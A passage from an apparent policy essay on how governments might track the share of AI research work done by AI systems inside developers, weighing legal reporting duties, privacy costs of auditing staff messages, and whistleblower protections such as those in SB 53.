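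A legal duty to report also has drawbacks. Some people with government experience at the Georgetown workshop said companies were quite willing to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict requirements might give company lawyers more say over what to share, and that a law might keep requiring figures that had become outdated. Governments can also use informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships. These may be enough for following the trend, but a company has little reason to volunteer a figure that would force it to pause.

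Staff privacy is harder to protect, because auditors may have to read people's messages to find out who led a piece of work. Removing names and excluding personal channels would help, and checking 400 items a month is much less intrusive than software that tracks every researcher's screen. But researchers who knew that outsiders might read their messages could start making more decisions by phone or in person. The written record would then miss more of the human work, making AI's share look higher.

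Employees are also the most likely to notice a false figure. Toner and colleagues point out that most whistleblower protections cover only illegal conduct, so an employee who reports a worrying but lawful practice may have none. SB 53 includes protections designed for employees of frontier AI companies. If a law required developers to report their automation share accurately, falsifying it would be illegal, and the ordinary protections would probably apply as well. None of this would help with a foreign lab that refused to take part, for which governments might have to rely on intelligence gathering.
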